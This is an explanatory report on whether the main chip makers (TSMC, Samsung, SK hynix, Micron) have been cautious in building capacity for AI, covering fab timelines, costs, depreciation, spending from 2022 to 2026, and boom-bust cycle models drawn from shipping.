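# Why established chip makers may be cautious about expanding capacity for AI

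## How chip capacity is built and who builds it

Semiconductor manufacturing capacity is the number of silicon wafers that chip factories can process in a given time, usually a month. A wafer is a thin disc, 300 millimetres across in modern plants, on which a manufacturer forms many chips at once before cutting them apart. A factory, or fab, for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars. A few established companies own nearly all the fabs that matter for AI: TSMC of Taiwan in advanced processors, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in memory. Their spending reached record levels in 2026, but buyers still could not get all the chips they wanted. One explanation is that the manufacturers build too little because they remember past gluts, when new fabs opened as demand was falling and some owners went bankrupt. Others think the manufacturers are being prudent, or are already building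 too much. To judge between these views, readers need to know how long a fab takes to build, what it costs, and what happens to those costs when orders stop.

### The parts of an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, and AMD, Google and Amazon design others. Data centre operators buy an accelerator as a single component, but its parts come from separate production lines, and a shortage of any one part delays the finished product.

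The logic chip does the computing. Nvidia and most other designers own no fabs, so they hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, TSMC makes more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers. Samsung and Intel also run leading-edge foundries but do far less of this work.

Beside the logic chip sit several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack consists of chips of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, piled on top of one another and wired vertically so that data reaches the processor quickly. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Under each stack lies a base die, a chip that manages the traffic between memory and processor. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company listed HBM base dies among the uses of its 3-nanometre process,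 so HBM now draws on foundry capacity as well as memory capacity. (The "3 nanometres" names a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer measures anything on the chip.)

Advanced packaging joins the logic chip and the memory stacks on a shared layer of very fine wiring. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, and Intel's rival version is EMIB. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July 2026, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that packaging supply was so tight that it limited customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's alternative because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. AI servers also need flash storage, which keeps data when the power is off. The Japanese company Kioxia is one of its main makers.

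### From decision to first sale

TSMC's Arizona site illustrates the sequence, because in January 2026 the company had a project there at almost every stage. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), managers said they had just bought a second large plot of land and were applying for permits for a fourth fab and a first packaging plant. Builders had started on the third fab and finished the second, which was due to receive its tools during 2026. The company had been selling chips from the first fab in volume since the end of 2024.

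A chip maker first constructs the factory, or fab. The costly part of the building is the cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and tightly controlled temperature and vibration, since a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The company then brings in machines that deposit, etch, clean and measure layers of material, and lithography machines that print the circuit patterns. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the newest processes need. Engineers install and adjust the machines, run test wafers, and work to improve the yield, which is the share of chips that function. Customers run their own checks before they accept products from the new line, a step called qualification. The manufacturer then ramps up, adding machines and starting more wafers each month until the fab is full.

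Wei's standard figures are two to three years to build a fab and another one to two to ramp it up, so full output comes three to five years after the decision to build. In January Wei said that TSMC's 2026 spending would add "almost none" to that year's output and only a little to 2027's. The company was aiming to increase supply in 2028 and 2029. A manufacturer that expands during a shortage is therefore betting on the market several years later.

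A new generation of technology takes longer still. In July TSMC estimated that its coming A14 process would take five to seven years, including development, construction and ramp-up. Wei says a chip designer needs two or three years to learn to use a new process fully, then one or two more to bring an approved product to volume production. Some of this work overlaps with construction, which is one reason TSMC talks to customers about their needs at least two to three years ahead.

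Lead times are less rigid than Wei's favourite phrase, "no shortcuts", suggests. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, less than two years later, as 张 reported in *台积电法说会*. Much of this speed is probably because TSMC already has a cluster of fabs there and its engineers know the process well, though the company may also have begun preparations before the announcement. The same report says the target for the second Arizona fab has moved from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter of that year. Both projects gained only months, at sites where TSMC had already done the slow work.

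A manufacturer can produce more wafers from its existing fabs while it waits for new ones. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production, shifting work between neighbouring process generations and raising the productivity of existing lines. Wei said in January that the company would rely on productivity gains for extra output in 2026 and 2027.

### The price of a fab

In late November 2026 TSMC applied for local tax relief on a possible fab in Brazos County, Texas. The application puts the cost of this one fab at $22.6 billion, with about $14 billion for machinery and $8.6 billion for buildings and property, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵*. Construction would start in 2027 and commercial production of 2-nanometre or more advanced chips in 2031. TSMC has not committed to the site. WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026) describes Arizona as a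 serious alternative, with suppliers and training programmes already in place, and TSMC told the Texan authorities that the tax relief was essential to its choice. An applicant for tax relief has some reason to make a project look large, so the total is better read as planned spending than as a confirmed cost.

The timing of the spending matters as much as the total. TSMC budgeted most of the tools for its planned Texas fab for 2030 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*), so more than half of the fab's cost would fall due about three years after ground-breaking. A company can build the shell early and decide on much of the equipment later, though it has to allow for the queue at the tool makers.

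Costs per unit of capacity have risen steeply. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, an analyst firm's study, puts the cost of building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month at roughly $16 billion for the 5-nanometre generation and an estimated $28 to $30 billion for 2-nanometre. TSMC does not publish such figures, but its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January that each thousand wafers of monthly capacity costs substantially more at 2 nanometres than at 3, and will cost more again at A14. He attributed the increase to more expensive tools and more complex processes.

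A fab has little value outside chipmaking, but chip makers can reuse some of the investment if their plans change. TSMC intends to close two old plants that process smaller wafers and use the space to support leading-edge production. Equipment is harder to reuse. According to Creative Strategies, manufacturers could keep using 60 to 70 percent of their equipment at the last major change of generation. The firm expects that share to fall sharply at the newest generations, because the transistors have a different structure and some of the power wiring moves to the back of the wafer.

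### Depreciation and the cost of an idle line

When a company buys a $14 billion set of tools, its accountants spread the expense over the years in which they expect the tools to be useful, charging part of it to each year's results. This is called depreciation. The yearly charge shows how much the fab has to earn to recover the cash already spent.

Chip makers depreciate their tools over a short period, though their buildings last much longer. On TSMC's April call, the Bank of America analyst Haas Liu noted that 3-nanometre production began to ramp up in late 2022 and that some of its equipment would be fully depreciated by 2027, which implies a period of about five years.

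The effect on the cost of a wafer follows from simple division. Let F be the yearly fixed cost of a fab, K the number of wafers it could make in a year, u the share of that capacity in use, and v the cost of the materials that each wafer consumes. Then:

cost per wafer = v + F / (u × K)

If a 2-nanometre fab that produces 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year, costs $29 billion, the middle of Creative Strategies' range, and tools make up the same share as in the Texas plan, the tools cost about $18 billion and the buildings $11 billion. If the company writes off the tools evenly over five years and the buildings over twenty, depreciation alone is about $4.15 billion a year. That is about $6,900 per wafer when the fab is full and $13,800 at half capacity. The inputs are rough and the building life is an assumption, but under any plausible change to them, depreciation per wafer would still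 double at half capacity.

Most of the other costs of a fab also continue when orders stop. The air system has to keep running to keep the cleanroom clean, and tools still need maintenance. A company that expects to reopen can hardly dismiss engineers it took years to train. Property tax and any loan interest are still due. Idling a line saves mainly on raw wafers, chemicals, gases and part of the electricity, so a manufacturer with spare capacity will often keep producing at any price above v, even though it loses money on the fab as a whole.

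Even a successful fab lowers profits at first, because the charges begin before the line is full. TSMC expected the start of 2-nanometre production to take three to four percentage points off its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) in the second half of 2026, despite the strongest demand it had ever seen. But Huang said in April that margins on a process are generally very high once its tools are fully depreciated. In the example above, the charge per wafer would fall from $6,900 to about $900 in the sixth year.

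A fab's most profitable years are therefore the ones furthest from the decision to build it, which are also the hardest to forecast. Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, pointed out in January that revenue from a new TSMC process used to peak in its second or third year of mass production and now keeps rising into the fourth or fifth. Wei attributed this to successive waves of customers adopting each process. If the pattern lasts, a new logic fab is a safer investment than it was a decade ago.

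### Named customers and open markets

Foundries and memory makers face the same economics but have different kinds of customer. A foundry makes chips from its customers' designs. Each design is fitted to that foundry's process, so moving it to a competitor means redoing much of the work. Wei told analysts in July, repeating a customer's remark, that choosing a foundry is not like buying milk at a 7-Eleven. TSMC therefore knows who will use a new fab and roughly for which products. If one customer cuts its orders, its finished chips are of no use to anyone else, but TSMC can give the unused capacity to another customer that uses the same process, so the main danger is that many customers overestimate demand at the same time.

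Ordinary DRAM is closer to a commodity. Industry standards fix how the chips behave, so a computer maker can replace Micron's with Samsung's at little cost, and the price depends on the manufacturers' total output. A memory maker has to guess both what buyers will want and how much capacity its rivals are building.

*AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) reported that in January 2026 analysts expected revenue per bit from conventional DRAM to rise within the year by 116% at Samsung, 78% at SK hynix and 54% at Micron. Wei said in July that TSMC could not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers would not survive it. He admitted to envying a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was 67.7% that quarter. Memory makers earn more than a foundry at the top of a shortage because their prices rise so much, but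 their earnings suffer when supply overtakes demand and prices fall.

HBM falls between the two models. A few large buyers test and approve each supplier's product, and its price moves less. The forecasts that Jishnu and Ansari collected had HBM prices rising by 8% at Samsung, 1% at SK hynix and 22% at Micron. But manufacturers make HBM on the same production lines as ordinary DRAM, and the early steps, which form memory cells on a wafer, are largely the same. To make HBM, the company switches to a different chip design, etches vertical channels through the silicon and fills them with metal, thins the chips, and then stacks and bonds them with additional equipment. It can switch a line from one product to the other within months if it has enough stacking capacity.

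A manufacturer that moves wafers from ordinary memory to HBM takes more bits out of the ordinary market than it adds to the AI market. An HBM chip uses some of its area for vertical channels and the many extra connections that make it fast, so fewer bits fit on each wafer. Stacking the chips then wastes some good ones, because one bad bond can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve bonding steps succeeded 99% of the time, about 11% of the stacks would still fail. By reducing the supply of ordinary memory, demand from data centres has raised the price of memory for phones and PCs.

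There are few quick ways to relieve the shortage. Micron arranged to use DRAM capacity at Powerchip, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and relied on its existing cleanrooms in Taiwan, while its new American fabs were still several years from production.

The shared line protects a single memory maker against a fall in HBM orders, because the fab can switch to ordinary memory instead of sitting idle. It protects the industry as a whole much less. If all three companies switched back at once, each wafer would yield more bits than it did as HBM, and the extra supply would push down prices for everyone.

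## What counts as cautious: spending compared with demand, 2022 to 2026

Whether these companies have been cautious depends on what their spending is compared with. Observers who agree on every figure in TSMC's record 2026 budget can still disagree about whether the company is timid.

The simplest measure of caution is how fast a company's capital spending, the money it puts into buildings and equipment, grows from year to year. A second is capital intensity, which is capital spending divided by revenue. A third compares the capacity a company adds with its own forecast of demand. This comes closest to the ordinary meaning of caution, since a company that builds less than it expects to sell has chosen to hold back or has met some obstacle. A fourth compares a chip maker's spending with that of its customers, above all the hyperscalers, the large cloud and internet companies that buy most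 AI chips.

All four measures can mislead. A company that cut its budget sharply last year will show rapid growth this year. Capital intensity moves with prices, and in memory it can fall by half without any change in what a company builds. Managers publish only parts of their demand forecasts. Customers' budgets also pay for land, power equipment and Nvidia's profits, so a chip maker can keep customers supplied without increasing its spending as fast as they do.

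### Five years of budgets

The table gives each company's capital spending, with the change from the previous year in brackets and capital intensity after the semicolon. The figures for 2022 to 2024 are rounded from the companies' annual accounts. Samsung's figures cover its whole chip division, including its foundry. Micron's financial years end around the start of September, and its figures are net of government subsidies. The last column gives the combined figures for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta.

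| Year | TSMC | Samsung (chips) | SK hynix | Micron | Four hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $36.3bn; 48% | KRW 47.9tn; 49% | about KRW 19tn; 43% | $12.0bn; 39% | about $150bn |
| 2023 | $30.4bn (−16%); 44% | KRW 48.4tn (+1%); 73% | less than half of 2022; about 25% | $7.0bn (−42%); 45% | about $150bn |
| 2024 | $29.8bn (−2%); 33% | KRW 46.3tn (−4%); 42% | about double 2023; about 25% | $8.1bn (+16%); 32% | about $230bn |
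| 2025 | $40.9bn (+37%); 34% | KRW 47.5tn (+3%); 37% | higher again | $13.8bn (+70%); 37% | about $400bn |
| 2026 | budget of $60–64bn (+47% to +56%); about 35% | forecast of KRW 76.8tn (+62%); 15% in January–September | about 30% of revenue, as planned in November 2025 | about $20bn (+45%), as planned in December 2025 | more than $600bn, as planned early in the year |

In 2025 the four hyperscalers spent more than two and a half times as much as in 2022. Over the same period, TSMC's spending rose by 13% and Samsung's did not rise. For every dollar the hyperscalers spent, TSMC spent about 24 cents in 2022 and about 10 cents in 2025. Much of the hyperscalers' extra spending went on things TSMC does not make, but that can hardly explain a drop this large.

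No company publishes yearly figures comparing its capacity with its own demand forecast, but managers have revealed enough to make the comparison for parts of 2026.

### TSMC's two cuts and its recovery

TSMC had spent about $66 billion across 2021 and 2022, during the pandemic shortages. Its revenue then fell by about 9% in 2023 as people bought fewer phones and computers, and cutting the budget that year was an ordinary response. The second cut, in 2024, is harder to explain, because TSMC spent slightly less than in 2023 even though its revenue grew by 30% and the hyperscalers raised their spending by about half. Plants take a long time to build, so the ones TSMC did not start in 2023 and 2024 are among those its customers lack now. This is the main basis for the analyst Ben Thompson's charge that TSMC underinvested.

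TSMC changed course in 2025. For 2026 it first budgeted $52 to $56 billion, then raised the range to $60 to $64 billion in July. In October it raised its forecast of the year's sales growth to 44% but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The budget had still risen slightly faster than expected sales since January, even though holding it in October looks like hesitation. The middle of the range was about 35% of forecast revenue in October, compared with about 34% in January, when TSMC expected growth of close to 30%.

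Some of the extra money covers higher prices rather than extra capacity. When an analyst asked in July what had driven the increase, Wei cited rising demand first and inflation second, because TSMC was paying more for its tools. If the company spent the same share of revenue in 2026 as in 2022, its budget would be about $84 billion. That is a high benchmark, because 2022 spending came just before sales fell, but it shows that a record budget can still be modest as a share of revenue.

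TSMC's forecasts have been too low. In January it expected total revenue to grow by nearly 25% a year from 2024 to 2029, and revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage. Sales grew by 36% in 2025 and should grow by 44% in 2026, so growth of about 16% a year from 2027 to 2029 would now be enough to reach the 2029 figure. In July Wei declined to give a new forecast for AI accelerators, saying that the number kept rising. A company that carefully plans its capacity around forecasts that are too low will build too little, even if it does not intend to hold back.

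Capacity for the newest chips is growing quickly. In July, an analyst cited a plan TSMC had shown customers for its 2-nanometre capacity to grow by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and Wei replied that the figure was now bigger. In October, the company said this capacity would more than double in 2027, as 张 reported. Total capacity has historically grown far more slowly, by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the October call.

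TSMC agrees that this is not enough. It expects supply in 2027 to be tighter than in 2026. When a Deutsche Bank analyst suggested in July that demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips was 30% to 50% above what the company could supply, Wei would not give a number but called the gap very big. This shortage is evidence about the decisions of 2023 and 2024 more than about the present budget, which will mostly affect supply in 2028 and 2029. TSMC has not published a demand forecast for those years detailed enough to test the budget against.

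TSMC has made only loose commitments beyond 2026. In 2021 it announced a three-year spending total. Asked in July to do so again, Huang said only that spending over the next three years would be even more significantly above that of the last three, which was $101 billion. If TSMC spends $62 billion in 2026, it could match that total with $39 billion over 2027 and 2028 combined, so it has committed to very little. It also raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion, but gave no schedule. Wei said the timing would depend on the market. Analysts at Morningstar, an investment research firm, suspect that TSMC is being vague so that it can slow down if AI data centre construction pauses.

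Investors assume that TSMC's capital spending will not slow down. 张 gives an average analyst forecast of $75 billion for 2027, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. These figures are roughly 21% to 45% above the midpoint of the 2026 budget. SK hynix's finance chief expects the large cloud companies to raise their spending by more than 60% in 2027, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). If both sets of forecasts are right, TSMC's spending will again grow more slowly than its customers' spending.

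### The memory makers in 2023

The memory companies entered 2023 with falling prices and large stocks of unsold chips. SK hynix cut investment by more than half, as it had already announced, and Micron cut by about 42%. Kioxia also held back on investment. These cuts were deep, but companies losing money on most of what they sold had few other choices, so it would be odd to treat the cuts as a free decision about AI demand.

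Samsung, by contrast, kept its capital spending level that year, even though its chip division lost nearly KRW 15 trillion and reduced output at its existing lines. Its capital intensity rose from 49% to 73% only because revenue fell by about a third, so the rise didn't indicate greater confidence. The measure is close to useless for a memory maker unless one corrects for prices.

The memory market had recovered by the autumn of 2024, so Samsung's restraint was a choice. The company told investors that it was considering spending about as much in 2025 as in 2024 and putting conversion ahead of expansion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics "Next Year Priority Investments in HBM R&D Complex, Back-end Process"*. Conversion means refitting an existing line for a newer process or a more valuable product. It can yield more bits from each wafer but adds few wafers, and a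 line usually loses output while engineers refit it. The plan also included cleanrooms for the medium and long term, but the chip division's annual spending stayed between KRW 46 trillion and KRW 49 trillion from 2022 to 2025, which is little change for the largest memory maker during a boom.

### Samsung's November 2025 statement

Samsung made the clearest statement of caution by any of the four companies in November 2025. It told investors at a Morgan Stanley event that it would put long-term profitability ahead of rapid expansion, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025), which drew on the Korean newspaper Hankyung. PC Gamer's *Memory crisis and sky-high DRAM prices could run past 2028* quotes a representative as saying "we will minimize the risk of oversupply". Samsung could fill only about 70% of its DRAM orders at the time. It was also reluctant to sign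 multi-year supply contracts, because it did not want to commit large volumes to particular customers while prices were rising fast.

In the same weeks, SK hynix sounded less cautious than Samsung, which had spoken of wanting to avoid a glut. SK hynix planned to invest about 30% of its 2026 revenue and to move about half of its ordinary DRAM capacity to its newest process, but warned that it still could not meet demand and that the shortage would continue.

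The general meaning of Samsung's statements is clear, but they reached English readers secondhand and in translation, so the exact wording should not carry much weight. Samsung's reluctance to sign long contracts makes its motive harder to judge. A company worried mainly about oversupply should welcome customers who will commit for years. Samsung's refusal makes more sense if it expected prices to rise soon, though it could have wanted both to avoid a glut and to profit from a shortage.

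Samsung's investment was bolder than its statements. In October 2025 it planned to spend KRW 47.4 trillion that year, including KRW 40.9 trillion on chips, and was wary of the second half of 2026, according to Quartr's *Samsung Electronics (005930) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Samsung's *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* (2026) reports that it spent KRW 52.7 trillion, including KRW 47.5 trillion on chips. Chip spending was therefore KRW 6.6 trillion higher than the company had expected with two months of the year left. Some of the difference may reflect when payments were due, but this is not the spending of a company holding back on construction. In November 2025, Samsung also announced that it would resume work on P5, a large fab at its Pyeongtaek site in South Korea that it had halted in early 2024, with the aim of starting production there in 2028.

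Outside forecasters believed the cautious statements. Tom's Hardware's *Memory makers have no plans to increase RAM production*, citing TrendForce, reported that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would spend $54 billion in 2026, with investment in DRAM up by 14% and no increase in the number of bits they could make. The forecast of no increase in bits cannot be quite right, because TrendForce also expected memory supply to grow by 23% in 2026 and demand by 35%. Denser chips from converted production lines probably account for much of that supply growth. The spending forecast soon looked low as well.

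### The expansion of 2026

In October 2026 Samsung forecast capital spending of KRW 84.4 trillion for the year, including about KRW 76.8 trillion (about $57 billion) for chips (鲍, 2026, *三星电子Q3营收再创新高，季度营业利润首次破百万亿韩元，但净利仍低于预期*). The chip figure includes Samsung's foundry and flash storage, so it is not directly comparable with the $54 billion that TrendForce expected from three companies. Still, the fact that one company's forecast exceeded that sum suggests how much planned spending had risen in a year.

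Samsung's chip division had invested KRW 52.8 trillion by the end of September, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026). To reach the forecast, the division would have to spend KRW 24 trillion in the last quarter, more than a third above its quarterly average for the first three.

Its revenue over those nine months was KRW 356 trillion, so its capital intensity was only 15%, the lowest in the table. The ratio was this low because Samsung's memory sold for about 3.7 times its average 2025 price. At 2025 prices, the chip division's revenue would have been about KRW 111 trillion and its capital intensity about 48%, well above the 37% of 2025. The same calculation implies that Samsung shipped only about 16% more memory than at its average rate in 2025. The division earned more than four times as much as in the same months of 2025, mostly because each bit sold for more.

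SK hynix also changed course and will raise capital spending significantly again in 2027 to buy tools for advanced processes, bring its first fab at Yongin into production and speed up construction elsewhere. The ratio it announced in November 2025 is no longer a very useful guide, because 30% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone would be about KRW 31 trillion, well above what it spent in all of 2022. It now sells more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements, whereas a year earlier it relied on short contracts.

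On the October call that 董 reported, its managers said customers still wanted more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply. They also said it had in effect sold all its DRAM and HBM capacity to 2029, counting volumes still under negotiation. They expect the overall DRAM market to grow by about 25% in 2027. That forecast covers only the demand the industry can meet, so it reflects the shortage and is a poor guide to how much customers would buy if supply were not limited.

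The managers also warned that more investment and more fabs do not increase output by the same proportion. The shift to HBM lowers the number of bits per wafer, and each new generation of DRAM shrinks the memory cells by less. A company can therefore double its budget and add much less than double the bits. This weakens the claim that the 2026 budgets prove caution has ended, but it also means that a shortage is not proof that companies refused to build.

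Less information is available about Micron's spending in 2026. In December 2025, it planned to raise spending by about 45% in its current fiscal year. This was a smaller increase than Samsung's, but Micron's spending had already grown by 70%. PC Gamer reported that Micron was also planning a DRAM fab in Japan that would cost nearly $10 billion and ship its first chips in the second half of 2028.

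### Unwilling or unable

The Asian companies have the money to expand. At the end of September TSMC held about $126 billion in cash and securities, and SK hynix's cash exceeded its debts by KRW 98.7 trillion, according to 杨 (2026), *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK hynix plans to return about KRW 100 trillion to shareholders for 2026. That is more than Samsung's capital budget for the year. The payout alone does not show whether SK hynix is being cautious. The company may have chosen not to spend the money on fabs, or it may already have ordered every tool it can get and have no better use for the cash.

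Samsung and SK Hynix blame physical limits for the memory shortage. According to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, both companies expect shortages to last for years despite higher investment, because complex processes slow the arrival of new capacity. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) adds Samsung's forecast that demand from AI will far exceed the industry's supply in 2027. Memory makers have an interest in this explanation, because a shortage they can't prevent angers customers and regulators less than one that benefits them. The explanation therefore needs checking against what each limit would prevent.

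Cleanroom space is the firmest of these constraints for memory makers. Samsung ran its memory lines at 100% of capacity from January to September, so it had no idle equipment to switch on. SK hynix expects M15X, its newest fab in production, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and must then wait for its Yongin site to provide more space. But the shortage results from earlier decisions. The clearest example is Samsung's P5 fab, a large building that would now be much closer to completion if the company had not stopped work on it in early 2024.

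The supply of lithography machines limits how fast chip makers can expand over the next few years. ASML sold 113 new systems in the third quarter of 2026, up from 86 in the second, and said that its planned capacity would leave some demand unmet in 2027 and 2028, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Keeps 2026 Spending Plan at Up to $64 Billion* (2026). That count includes simpler machines, so it does not show how many extreme-ultraviolet machines, the scarcest kind, reached customers. An analyst on TSMC's July call mentioned that ASML had just announced more extreme-ultraviolet capacity for 2028. Until then, chip makers are partly competing for a fixed number of machines, so a company that expands faster by getting machines ahead of another does not speed up expansion across the industry.

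ASML's output also depends on what its customers told it earlier. ASML had little reason to enlarge its factories for 2026 after TSMC cut spending for two years and Micron and SK hynix cut theirs by much more. Those cuts and unforeseen demand probably both contributed to the present tool shortage, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Shortages of substrates, the layered boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the server, delay finished accelerators but do not stop anyone from building a fab. The same is true of shortages of HBM, packaging and testing machines. Wei said in July that testing machines were scarce, and in October an analyst asked TSMC about possible shortages of HBM, packaging and ABF, the insulating film used in substrates. If anything, such shortages give a foundry a reason to wait, because extra wafers are of little use when customers cannot get them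 packaged, tested and mounted.

TSMC had secured the tools for the expansion it had planned, but not necessarily enough for a larger one. In July Huang said "we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans", since the company had arranged its tools with suppliers well in advance. In October he repeated the point about advance planning but conceded that equipment supply was tight. The two statements are consistent because the first covered only the planned expansion. The size of that plan was still largely the company's choice in July, but by October TSMC may have had little room to exceed it.

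TSMC's spending fell from $15.7 billion in the second quarter to $13.8 billion in the third, although revenue rose by 16%. TSMC would have to spend $30.5 billion in the first and fourth quarters combined to reach even the bottom of its budget range. Late deliveries could explain this pattern, but so could uneven timing of payments to builders and tool makers. The company still says it will spend the full budget.

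### Where the word fits

The best evidence that TSMC was cautious is from 2024, when its sales and its customers' budgets rose but its own spending did not. Its 2023 spending cut was more ordinary caution, since sales were falling. In 2025 and 2026 the company expanded quickly but kept its budget close to a third of revenue, and its forecasts lagged the market. Its managers prefer the word "disciplined", which seems fair for those two years, while "cautious" is fair only in comparison with the hyperscalers' spending or the larger share of revenue TSMC spent in 2022.

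Samsung was cautious in 2024 and most of 2025, when it halted a fab, favoured conversion and kept its chip budget flat. It was not cautious in 2023, when it kept investing despite heavy losses, and it had already begun to expand by the time its representative spoke of oversupply in November 2025. SK hynix and Micron cut back most in 2023, under financial pressure, and raised their spending in each of the next two years.

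None of the four companies was cautious in 2026, judging by its spending growth or its spending plans. Their customers were short of chips that year mainly because of projects the companies chose not to start in 2023 and 2024. Any theory about how remembering past gluts affects chip makers has to explain those choices.

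## Why shortages turn into gluts, and the record since 1985

The manufacturers made those choices during or soon after a glut, which had followed the chip shortages of 2020 to 2022. Shortages and gluts have alternated for most of the industry's history. Each helps cause the other because manufacturers decide how much capacity to build when prices are at one extreme and sell the output years later, when prices may be at the other.

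A cycle usually starts when demand grows faster than manufacturers expected. New fabs take years to fill, so buyers bid against each other for a nearly fixed quantity. Memory prices can rise a long way before buyers stop buying, because servers and phones need memory and there is no substitute. In April 2026 the market research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that prices would rise over the year by 125% for DRAM and 234% for flash storage, and that memory revenue would roughly triple. Nearly all the extra revenue would therefore come from higher prices rather than more chips.

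High prices give every manufacturer the same reason to build, and the cash to do it. The companies order new fabs at about the same time, and the fabs take about equally long to build, so the new capacity tends to arrive together. Prices then fall, often below the full cost of production. The owners stop building new fabs but keep existing ones running, because most of the costs continue even if production stops. Demand keeps growing and overtakes capacity after a few years, and prices soar again.

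### An example with three firms

Suppose the price of a chip is 100 minus the number sold, and three equal firms make 60 chips between them, so the price is 40. If the full cost of a chip, including a normal return on the fab, is also 40, nobody has a reason to build capacity or leave the market.

Demand now rises, so that the price is 130 minus the number of chips sold. The firms can still make only 60 chips, so the price jumps to 70. They earn 30 above full cost on each chip, or 1,800 in total each period. The market can absorb 30 more chips before the price returns to 40. If each firm adds 10, output reaches 90 and the boom ends without a glut.

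But suppose each firm assumes the other two won't expand. Adding 20 chips then looks safe, because total output would be 80 and the price 50. If all three reason this way, output reaches 120 and the price falls to 10. The industry now loses 30 on each of 120 chips, or 3,600 a period, twice what it earned during the shortage. Every fab will keep running as long as the materials for a chip cost less than 10. For the price to return to 40 without closures, demand would have to rise again by as much as it did in the boom.

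None of these firms misjudged demand, but misjudging it can lead to the same price. Suppose each firm correctly allows for its rivals and adds only 10 chips, but demand falls back to its old level before the fabs open. The price is then 100 minus 90, which is again 10. A manager who looks only at the price can't tell whether the industry overbuilt or demand fell.

### Evidence from cargo ships

The best-known test of whether firms neglect their rivals comes from shipping. Dry bulk ships carry loose cargo such as coal, iron ore and grain. Owners trade them second-hand, so it is possible to calculate what a buyer at any date went on to earn from hiring out the ship and from the change in its value. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) does this for 1976 to 2010. When ships were earning a lot, second-hand prices were high and owners ordered many new ships. Buyers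 at those times went on to earn poor returns.

Poor returns after booms aren't enough to prove that owners made a mistake, because owners might knowingly accept lower returns in good times, when money is easy to borrow. Greenwood and Hanson built a model in which owners make two errors and estimated how large those errors would have to be to explain the returns.

In the model, a ship's earnings depend on the state of demand, A, and the size of the whole fleet, Q:

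earnings = A − B × Q − costs

B is the amount by which one more ship lowers everyone's earnings. Owners order ships when a ship's market price, which reflects the earnings they expect, is above the cost of building one. They order more when the gap is larger, though a factor k makes rapid expansion expensive.

The first error is that owners expect a surge in demand to fade more slowly than it does. The second is that they underestimate how much their rivals will expand. If the fleet is about to grow by 100 ships, owners expect it to grow by only θ × 100, where θ lies between 0 and 1. An owner with θ = 1 fully accounts for rivals, and one with θ = 0 ignores them, like the firms in the example above.

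Greenwood and Hanson (2013), in an *Internet Appendix* to the study, work out how the fleet then behaves. Let g be the share of the gap between the present fleet and its long-run size that the industry closes in a year, and let r be the return that owners require. Then g is the positive solution of

θkg² + (kr + θB)g = B

Suppose, for example, that B/k = 0.5 and the required return is 10%. Owners who allow fully for their rivals close 47% of the gap between the fleet's current and long-run size each year, so the fleet approaches its long-run size smoothly. If θ is 0.5, they close 71%. If θ is 0.2, they close 116%, so the fleet overshoots, earnings drop below normal, and the industry has to shrink again. These owners don't expect to overshoot because they think the industry will close only 23% of the gap. Overshooting is more likely when demand responds little to price (a large B) or when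 firms can expand cheaply (a small k).

This equation does not include the persistence of demand. Owners who overestimate how long high demand will last order too many ships for a temporary boom, but that error alone can't make the fleet swing back and forth around a steady level of demand. The two errors also reinforce each other, because owners who expect a boom to last order more ships, and each owner then underestimates a larger wave of orders.

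Greenwood and Hanson estimated the model by choosing the values that made its simulated prices, orders and returns most like the real ones. The model matched the data only when it included both errors, but modest errors were enough to produce very large swings in prices and investment. This makes the theory easier to believe for chip makers, because it does not require experienced managers to be foolish.

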